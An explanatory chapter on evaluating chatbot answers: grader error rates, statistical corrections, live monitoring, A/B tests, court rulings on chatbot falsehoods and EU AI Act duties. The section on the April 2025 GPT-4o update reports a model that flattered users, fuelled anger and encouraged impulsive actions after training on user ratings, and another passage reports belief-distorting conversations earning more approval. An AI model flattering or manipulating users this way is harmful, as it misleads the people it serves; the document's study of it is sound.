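A groundedness grader gives each answer a pass or a fail, so its errors are easier to count. Before choosing graders for FACTS Grounding v2, Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates with human ratings of 320 answers. They report these results for the two they chose, with grounded answers as the items to be found:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
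| Accuracy | 75.94% | 71.56% |
| Precision | 85.71% | 89.27% |
| Recall | 83.33% | 72.62% |

These percentages are enough to work out the counts. Let G be the number of answers that people rated as grounded. Gemini's recall is 5/6, so it passed 5G/6 of them and wrongly failed G/6. Its precision is 6/7, so it passed one ungrounded answer for every six grounded ones, or 5G/36 in total. Its mistakes add up to G/6 + 5G/36 = 11G/36. An accuracy of 75.94% means 243 correct verdicts and 77 mistakes, so G = 77 × 36/11 = 252. That leaves 68 ungrounded answers, of which Gemini wrongly passed 35 and correctly failed 33.

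GPT-5 passed 183 of the 252 grounded answers (72.62%). Its precision was 89.27%, which means it passed 205 answers in all, 22 of them ungrounded. It rejected the other 46 ungrounded answers.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers passed, out of 252 | 210 | 183 |
| Ungrounded answers caught, out of 68 | 33 | 46 |
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 0.49 | 0.68 |
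| Youden's J | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that guesses or passes everything has a J of 0.

Gemini missed more than half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 missed a third. They also failed many grounded answers. Gemini failed 75 answers, of which only 33 were ungrounded, and GPT-5 failed 115, of which only 46 were. If a developer's staff reviewed every answer that one of these graders failed, they would find that most were grounded.

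A grader can have high accuracy and still miss most ungrounded answers. One that passed all 320 answers would be right 78.75% of the time, more often than either of the graders Google chose. The candidate with the highest accuracy, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 80.94%, caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Google sensibly chose by macro-F1 instead, which gives equal weight to the grounded and ungrounded classes.

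Gemini passed 76.6% of the answers, close to the true 78.75%, because its errors largely cancelled out: it wrongly failed 42 answers and wrongly passed 35. GPT-5 passed 64.1%. FACTS averages its graders' scores, which for these answers gives 70.3%, more than 8 points too low.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

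Let θ be the true share of good answers. The grader passes good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and bad ones at a rate of 1 − specificity:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J, which is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of the answers are good, this grader passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60% of them. If 80% are good, it passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The formula recovers the true rates from these pass rates: (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 is 0.50, and (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 is 0.80.

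So with this grader, the raw score is too high when a chatbot's true rate is below 75% and slightly too low when it is above 75%. The raw score also understates improvement. A rise from 50% to 80% appears as 18 points instead of 30, because the grader multiplies every difference by J.

Now suppose that a grader passes 70% of the answers in a shop's test, and that it makes errors at the same rates as in the FACTS comparison:

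| Grader | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (0.70 + 0.485 − 1) / 0.319 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | (0.70 + 0.676 − 1) / 0.403 | 93.5% |

Depending on the grader's error rates, a raw score of "70% grounded" could mean that the chatbot invents something in two answers out of five, or in one out of fifteen. A reader therefore learns very little from the score without those rates.

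The correction can also produce impossible results. With these error rates, GPT-5 would pass about 73% of the answers even if all of them were good. If it passed 80% of the shop's answers, the formula would estimate that 118% of them were good. That would suggest that the FACTS error rates don't apply to the shop. They probably don't, because FACTS documents run to 32,000 tokens and the shop's returns page has two sentences.

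### Margins of error and the size of the calibration set

To get error rates that do apply, the developer needs a calibration set, a sample of the system's own answers that both people and the grader have labelled. The corrected rate then has three sources of random error: the choice of questions in the test, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine them as follows, where p is the observed rate, n the number of answers graded, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set:

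variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The 95% confidence interval is roughly θ ± 1.96 × √variance, with small adjustments for small samples. The variance is divided by J², so a weak grader magnifies every error. With J at 0.32, the margin is about three times as wide as it would be without the division.

If the shop's test has 400 answers, the interval for the Gemini result runs from 36% to 81%, and the one for GPT-5 from 76% to 100%. Grading more answers would not help much, because even with an unlimited number, the margin for Gemini would still be 18 points either way.

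For Gemini, the corrected rate is uncertain mainly because there were few ungrounded answers to test it on. It caught 33 of 68, so from sampling error alone its true specificity could be anywhere between about 37% and 60%. The corrected rate is 58%, but it would be 33% at the lower specificity and 70% at the higher. For GPT-5, specificity matters less because a corrected rate of 93.5% leaves few ungrounded answers to miss. The largest source of error for GPT-5 is the estimate of sensitivity.

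Lee and colleagues give an example in which a developer needs about 200 labels to narrow the interval to a width of 10 points, but it is a special case. Its observed rate is 30% and its specificity 0.7, so the corrected rate is exactly zero. With the same grader and a true rate of 80%, their variance formula gives about 560 labels for the same width if half of the labelled answers are bad, and about 475 if there are about half as many bad answers as good ones.

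People could get the same margin without a grader by labelling about 250 randomly chosen answers. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than this for the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it is more precise only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are below about 0.85, it is never more precise. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough on a collection of human votes between chatbots, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

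The advantage of a grader is that once people have labelled 500 answers to calibrate it, it can score any number of later tests, as long as its error rates stay the same. A developer who needs only one figure for one report is better off having people label a sample.

Calibration is harder when the chatbot is good, because bad answers are rare. If 5% of the shop's answers are bad, 200 random labels will include only about ten of them, and a specificity of 0.7 estimated from ten answers has a margin of error of 28 percentage points. The developer can add bad answers from elsewhere, such as customer complaints. Picking answers because the grader marked them as bad would make its specificity look too high, because the calibration set would include too few of the bad answers that the grader misses.

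### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to make them more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The developer has the grader score all the answers and people label a random sample of them. PPI then adds the average gap between people and grader to the grader's overall score:

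PPI = grader's rate on all answers + (people's rate − grader's rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose the grader passes 78% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, people pass 84% and the grader passes 80%. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 78 + (84 − 80), or 82%.

A later version, PPI++, includes a weight λ that determines how much the grader counts:

PPI++ = people's rate + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the labelled answers)

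With λ = 1 this is the same as PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the grader. The software sets λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. In the example, if the grader passed 150 of the 168 good answers in the sample and 10 of the 32 bad ones, λ is about 0.5 and the estimate is 84 + 0.5 × (78 − 80), or 83%.

PPI++ never divides by J. As the grader gets worse, λ approaches zero, so the developer is left with the human sample and loses nothing (Fiedler 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). The gain depends on the grader. In the example, PPI++ makes an estimate from 200 human labels about as precise as one from 270 human labels alone. With the error rates of the FACTS graders, 100 human labels would match only about 110 with Gemini and 113 with GPT-5, however many answers the models graded.

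PPI requires the labelled answers to be a fair sample of all the answers, while the Rogan-Gladen formula requires only that the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration and test sets. If a developer deliberately fills half of the calibration set with bad answers while 80% of the test answers are good, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of the calibration answers and 78% of the test answers. PPI then gives 78 + (50 − 60), or 68%, which is 12 points too low, while the Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

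Both methods can be erratic when there are very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when it also split the answers by the grader's confidence. The improvement was largest with the fewest labels.

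### When two models share a calibration

Reusing a calibration is risky when the developer compares two models, because the grader may not make the same errors on both. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so the true accuracy was known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two other models graded the answers, and Fiedler estimated the difference in several ways. The figures are percentage points, and a minus sign means that Qwen appears better:

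| Estimate of Gemma's lead (true value +4.8) | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared calibration multiplied Qwen's apparent lead by 2.6 with Mistral Large as grader and by 1.9 with Gemma 4 31B. When two rates are corrected with the same sensitivity and specificity, the difference between them equals the difference between the raw scores, divided by J. A shared calibration can therefore only enlarge the gap, never reverse its sign. The 95% intervals for the shared estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have taken Qwen's lead as established.

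Separate calibrations removed the false certainty, but the intervals from the Rogan-Gladen formula were too wide to use. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead.

Estimating J would have alerted the developer to the problem. The graders had a J of 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's, so they could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model separately, with an interval, and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share a calibration. This check can still miss a biased comparison. On maths questions the graders did better, with values of J between 0.40 and 0.67 and no clear difference between the models. The models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared calibration put Qwen ahead by 5.7 and 8.9 points,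 again with intervals that excluded zero.

A shop that moves its chatbot to another model is in the same position, especially if the grader belongs to the same family as one of the two models. It should have people label a sample of answers from both versions. If J is low for either version, the shop should make a weaker claim or label more answers, rather than look for the formula that gives the result it likes best.

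### Paired comparisons and clustered questions

Even with a perfect grader, a score has sampling error, because another set of questions would have given a slightly different result. When comparing two versions, the developer can reduce this error without adding questions by running both versions on the same questions and comparing their results on each one. Suppose the old version answers 320 of 400 questions correctly and the new one 336. If the two had answered different questions, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be 5.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

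Now suppose they answered the same questions, and the new version fixed 26 old mistakes and made 10 new ones. With b for the number fixed and c for the number broken, the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 2.9 points, so the improvement is probably real. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise.

The margin of error is wider when questions come in groups, such as several wordings of the same question. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If a test has 100 questions in four wordings each and r is 0.5, its 400 questions count as 160 independent ones, and the margin at 80% accuracy grows from 3.9 to 6.2 points.

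The bootstrap handles both problems without special formulas. The software draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, calculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For a paired comparison, the software should draw each question together with both versions' results, and for grouped questions it should draw whole groups. Lukassen and colleagues drew items rather than individual prompts because the 5,268 prompts in one of their tests were variants of only 439 items. For a corrected score, the software also has to redraw the calibration set each time, or the interval will be too narrow.

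### When people disagree about the right label

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt those labels. For example, Ahmed's two PhD students disagreed on nearly a quarter of theirs.

Mistakes in the human labels make a grader look worse than it is. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and people mislabel one answer in ten at random, they will mark 26 of every 100 answers as bad, of which 18 are bad and 8 are good. A perfect grader passes those 8, so its specificity appears to be 18/26, or 0.69. The Rogan-Gladen formula then adjusts the chatbot's score from 80%, which was correct, to 74%, the share of answers that people marked as good.

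Some of the ungrounded answers that the FACTS graders appeared to miss may be cases of this kind. The effect is strongest when bad answers are rare, because a few mislabelled good answers then make up a large share of the answers labelled bad. It therefore helps to have a second person check every answer where the grader and the first label disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. Checking only the disagreements would make the grader look better than it is, because mistakes it shares with the first label would stay hidden.

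Disagreement between people also limits how often a grader can agree with them. On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of the pairs without ties. If every pair were equally hard, each person would have sided with the majority about 89% of the time, so a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person on about 89% of the pairs. GPT-4's 85% is close to that limit. A grader can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than a group of them. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgment, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%, so not all of the original votes were firm opinions.

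Whether more labelling can resolve a disagreement depends on the question. If two employees of the shop disagree about whether "14 days" is correct, one of them is wrong, and the current terms of sale show which. If they disagree about whether an answer is helpful or polite enough, there may be no true label. The developer can then report what share of the raters approve of each answer and who the raters were.

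## Measuring answers after release

Once a product is in use, customers bring up new subjects for which the developer has no reference answers. Rao and colleagues point out that correct labels for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The documents also go out of date, as the shop's returns page did.

Live conversations contain private data too, which limits who may read them. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, a digital bank, masks names and sensitive financial details before using customers' conversations for evaluation, and limits access by role and time. Masking can remove details a reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer can't check whether the answer "You can still return them" was right if the delivery date is masked.

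### Grading a sample of live answers

Developers can still run groundedness and relevance graders, usually on a sample of live answers to save money. If the software picks answers at random, a customer who sends ten messages is ten times as likely to appear in the sample as one who sends a single message. Picking conversations at random, and then one answer from each, corrects this but gives less weight to long conversations, where early mistakes can carry over into later answers.

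Rare subjects need extra sampling. If 2% of answers are about repairs, a random sample of 400 will include only about eight of them. The shop can instead grade 200 repair answers and 200 others, then weight each group's result by its share of all answers. If 12% of the repair answers and 4% of the others are ungrounded, the overall rate is 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 4%, or about 4.2%. Without weighting, the sample would give 8%.

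These graders miss errors that come from the documents, such as the 14-day limit. They also can't measure whether a relevant answer solved the customer's problem.

### Setting an alarm limit

Suppose that 5% of the chatbot's answers are normally ungrounded and the shop checks 400 a day. The daily figure varies by chance, so the shop needs a limit above which it investigates. A common choice is three standard errors above the normal rate p, where n is the number of answers checked:

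limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 400 answers the limit is 8.3%. With 1,600 it is 6.6%, because four times as many answers halve the standard error.

These limits assume a perfect checker. A grader with a Youden's J of 0.6 shows a true rise of 3 points as only 1.8. If its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7, it fails 10% of the good answers and 70% of the bad ones. When 5% of answers are bad, it therefore fails 13% of all answers. The limit for this grader has to be calculated from 13%, because a limit of 8.3% would set off an alarm almost every day.

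The table shows what happens if the true rate rises from 5% to 8%:

| | 400 answers a day | 1,600 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Limit with a perfect checker | 8.3% | 6.6% |
| Chance of an alarm on a given day | 38% | 98% |
| Limit with the grader | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Chance of an alarm on a given day | 3% | 20% |

A lower limit catches more real changes but causes more false alarms. With a perfect checker and 400 answers a day, a limit of three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in 16 months. A limit of two standard errors, or 7.2%, would catch the rise on about 74% of days but give a false alarm about once a month. Rao and colleagues list baselines and alarm thresholds among the gaps in current practice, so developers have to choose this balance themselves. The shop could also combine four days of answers, which lowers the limit but delays the alarm.

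### Human review of a subsample

On a normal day, the grader in this example fails 52 of the 400 answers, and 14 of those are ungrounded. It passes the other 348, of which 6 are ungrounded. Staff who read only the failed answers would miss those 6 and would mostly see grounded answers that the grader wrongly failed. They should read a random sample of the passed answers too.

If staff find 14 bad answers among the 52 and one among 50 of the 348 passed answers, the estimated rate of bad answers is (14 + 348 × 1/50) / 400, or 5.2%. One more bad answer among the 50 would raise the estimate to 7.0%, and one fewer would lower it to 3.5%, so the shop should combine several weeks of reviews before relying on it.

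Reviewers can also compare an answer with the current terms of sale, so they are the most likely to notice an outdated page. But they see only what the customer typed, so if a customer forgot to mention that the headphones were a gift, the reviewer can't know that the advice was wrong.

### Ratings and complaints

Users rarely press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined about 6,300 conversations between Google's programmers and an internal coding assistant. The programmers rated 0.6% of the turns. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool that reviews research papers upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%.

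The people who respond may not be typical, and the direction of the bias is hard to predict. A participant in the NIST workshops expected pop-up surveys to attract mainly unhappy people, yet the votes on the paper reviewer were more often positive. A change in the share of positive ratings is more informative than the share itself, as long as the same kinds of customers keep rating.

Ratings also measure what people like, which may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

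Complaints reveal only the errors that customers discover. If the chatbot promises 60 days for returns when the limit is 30, and the shop refuses a parcel on day 45, the customer will probably complain. If it says 14 days, a customer on day 20 may keep the headphones, and the shop never learns of the mistake.

### Rephrasing and asking for a person

Customers also react in their next message, for instance by repeating the question or writing "that's not what I asked". Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of such messages. About 7% of all the programmers' messages were negative and 1% positive, so this method gave a signal 13 times as often as the buttons. The model's label matched the human one for 75% of 150 messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that negative feedback was frequent in later messages and positive feedback was rare.

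This signal over-represents people who stay and argue. A third of the conversations at Google had only one message from the user, so there was no reaction to classify. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that people can also be annoyed by a correct answer or content with a wrong one.

Many companies count how often customers ask for a person. Nubank's self-service rate is the share of sessions that customers complete without asking for one. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can raise its chatbot's satisfaction score by transferring difficult cases to staff early, which leaves the chatbot with only the easy ones. The self-service rate and the satisfaction score are best read together, but neither shows when a customer was told the wrong return period and left satisfied.

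Users' behaviour depends on the product's design as well as its answers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that, with the same model, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% after the editor stopped showing programmers suggestions they had already ignored.

### Comparing two versions on live traffic

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns customers to the old or new version over the same period. Both groups experience the same holidays, sales and technical faults, so a difference in results beyond chance must come from the difference between versions.

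A comparison of last month with this month lacks this protection. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a 54-day live study of a design tool whose underlying model was upgraded midway. The upgrade affected the metrics far more than the change under test did. Stopping the study early would also have been misleading, since an increase in users' corrections after nine days did not persist over the full period.

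Nubank first gives a new version to a small share of customers, often 1%, and increases the share if the results are good. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports one of Nubank's tests, in which an open-weight model replaced the existing one. The new model handled more cases, raising the self-service rate by 8.8 percentage points. Satisfaction, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, showed no clear change (−1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 1.6).

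Some developers also grade the answers from both versions, but here too a grader that is stricter with one version can make the worse version look better. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), the new version gives 2 percentage points more good answers. The grader passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new one's, so the new version appears 0.25 points worse. Grading more answers would make this wrong result look more certain.

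A short test also over-represents frequent users, who are the first to enter it, and can't detect harm that takes months to appear.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its offline and A/B tests, but had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

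The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

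The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings had affected the model as well as the tests, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An A/B test that counts the same kind of ratings is a poor way to evaluate a model trained to earn them.

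The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests, though that is easier to see in hindsight. The case shows that testers' impressions can reveal a property for which no test exists. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't judge from this case how much weight such impressions deserve in general. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

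### Whether test scores predict live quality

Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and live conversations for four released versions of Nubank's card-delivery chatbot. A simulator played the customers in 250 conversations per version, and the same five graders scored these and 1,000 real conversations per version. The correlation between simulated and live scores was 0.74. The simulated scores correctly ranked the best and worst versions but reversed the middle two. For the worst version, the average failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in live use.

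With only four versions, a correlation of 0.74 could easily be due to chance. The simulated customers also wrote far too much. They used 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. Even so, the method did better than a simpler simulator, which ranked the best version last.

An earlier comparison at Nubank used customer satisfaction as the live measure. Gupta and colleagues found that the two versions whose failures fell most in tests before release, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. A version whose test scores hardly improved had almost no gain. But later versions could look up deliveries and reissue cards, while the first could do neither, and any sensible test would easily detect differences that large. Nubank also used the scores to discard unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers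 would have rated those.

The largest of these comparisons gives less reason for confidence. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared predictions with live results for 489 pairs of versions of an assistant at Meta, taken from 27 experiments. The live results measured how much people used the assistant, not whether its answers were correct. Each method was given an F1 score for how well it predicted which versions would significantly raise or lower use. On 157 of the pairs, the best of five evaluators that Meta's teams already used had an F1 of only 46.7%.

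Li and colleagues' method scored 81.1% on 113 later pairs, compared with 34.3% for the classifier on which they built it. The improvement came mainly from comparisons between models of different capability levels, where the method also took the level into account. Between models of the same level, the method scored 66.7% and the classifier 63.0%, a difference that may be due to chance. A shop that changes a prompt is usually making a same-level comparison.

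A grader can also precisely measure something that has little to do with the live outcome. Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly each headline in 183 pairs told readers what the article contained. Differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. Similarly, a shop could improve its groundedness score and find that about as many customers still ask for a person.

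Schultzberg recommends collecting past changes of a similar kind and checking whether their test results predicted their live results. If they did, a team can release some changes without an A/B test. It should still A/B test a random selection of changes so that it notices if the scores stop predicting live results.

### Telling a changed model from changed questions

If the share of ungrounded live answers rises, the shop can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same day and with the same grader. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends running the same checks before release and on live traffic, and investigating when the results diverge. Once the shop has ruled out a change in the grader, the combination suggests where to look:

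| Fixed questions | Live sample | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Worse | New kinds of questions, or documents that the fixed set doesn't use |
| Worse | Worse | The model, the search or the documents |
| Worse | Steady | Outdated reference answers, or a fault that affects few customers |

In the second case, rerunning the saved passages shows whether the model has changed, for instance through an unannounced update by the provider. In the first case, the shop can divide the live sample by subject. Suppose it has just launched a new pair of headphones:

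| Subject | Ungrounded answers, both months | Share of answers in May | Share of answers in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older products | 4% | 90% | 60% |
| New headphones | 14% | 10% | 40% |
| All answers | | 5% overall | 8% overall |

The overall rate rose by 3 points although the chatbot handled each subject as well as before. Weighting June's rates by May's shares gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14, or 5%, the same as May's overall rate, which confirms that the change in the mix of questions caused the rise. The shop should first check what its documents say about the new headphones before considering a switch to another model.

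An outdated page may not affect either result if the reference answers are equally old. The shop can reduce this risk by recording when someone last checked each page and counting how many live answers rely on pages that nobody has checked for, say, three months.

### Turning live failures into test questions

Nubank responds to failures through two loops. When a grader finds a fault before release, such as a chatbot forgetting to verify an address, the team corrects the responsible instruction and tests again. The second loop is slower and uses live results. If one group of customers is persistently less satisfied, for example, the team may add a procedure or redesign a tool.

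At the shop, a customer might complain that the chatbot refused a return on day 20. An employee removes the customer's details, looks up the current return limit and records the question, the correct answer and its source. Someone then checks whether the page, the search or the model caused the error. The new test should include other wordings of the question and another product with the same kind of rule, since a correction that works only for the original wording is of little use. These questions go into the separate set for hard and risky questions.

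Complaints alone would give a one-sided test set, so the shop should also add questions from the random live sample, including some that the chatbot answered well. Li and colleagues tested a way to choose such questions, in which a language model read past conversations and selected the points where the quality of the reply would have mattered most. Tests using 100 selected examples predicted live results with an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for random examples. With 1,000 examples, the advantage was only 2.9 points. The result comes from an exploratory analysis of six experiments, but it suggests that careful selection matters most when the test set is small.

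## What the figures do for customers, regulators and the public

So far, the application developer has measured its chatbot for its own use, but courts, regulators, buyers and the public also have reasons to ask for the results. The developer can't simply refer them to the provider's published scores, because those scores measure performance on other tasks and the developer is usually responsible for what its own product tells people.

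### Who answers for a false answer

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and Air Canada later refused the reduction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

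Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model, but a groundedness check against the linked page would have exposed the error.

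The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that described its two managing directors, the social media personalities "Dr Rick and Dr Nick", as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. After a complaint, Aesthetify stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, but the court still banned it from repeating the claims. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the answers as the company's own conduct because it was responsible for the chatbot and had enough influence over it.

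Aesthetify argued that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which did not contain the false claims, and that people know chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many customers particularly trust a computer's answer. They added that the company should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and could have prevented the false answers before launch. Obvious questions about qualifications, prices and rights therefore belong in a developer's test set. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not be final, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

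Later that month, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results (LG München I, 2026). Some of them had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. According to the publishers, the summaries had mixed in information about other companies, much like the merged biographies that D-FActScore was designed to detect. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land reports that it held that Google could check an overview's groundedness by comparing it with the sources on which it was based.

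Test results would carry different weight in these cases. The Canadian tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so records of testing could have helped the airline. In Hamm, the main question was whether the company itself had misled consumers, and careful testing would not have made the false answers lawful. In a case like that, testing is useful because it can find a false answer before a customer does.

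Even a rare error can be expensive after an injunction. The Munich court threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. If a chatbot answers a question correctly in all of n independent test runs, the upper 95% confidence limit for its error rate is about 3/n, so a hundred correct answers are still consistent with an error rate of 3%. A developer should add a filter for the few statements that a chatbot must never make, although the filter can miss unusual wordings.

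As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling. However, a California law from 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable and who else was at fault. For an application developer, that evidence could include its own test records and what the provider had told it about the model.

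### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, disclose accuracy figures. The rule doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions about returns. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, which under the Act is usually the application developer, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the system's instructions for use.

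The Act sets no minimum score and prescribes no metric. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives "F1 = 0.91" on a test set for the intended purpose as an example of a declaration. This is more useful than "high accuracy", but a buyer also needs to know whether the F1 measures shared words, supported claims or correct short answers. If it measures shared words, even 0.91 is weak evidence of accuracy, because the wrong answer about headphones scored 0.86.

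Article 72 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check whether it still meets the requirements. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, lists an alert system that warns people when performance drops. The alarm limits from the previous section could trigger these warnings.

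Article 53 separately requires companies that train general-purpose models to give developers who build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data, but not a score on the developer's own questions.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
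|---|---|---|
| Inform developers who build on a general-purpose model | The company that trains the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Declare accuracy and monitor high-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | The system's provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Do the same for high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety laws | The system's provider | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu and are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The delay doesn't affect the rulings in Hamm and Munich, which are based on older German law.

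### Tests by fact-checkers and broadcasters

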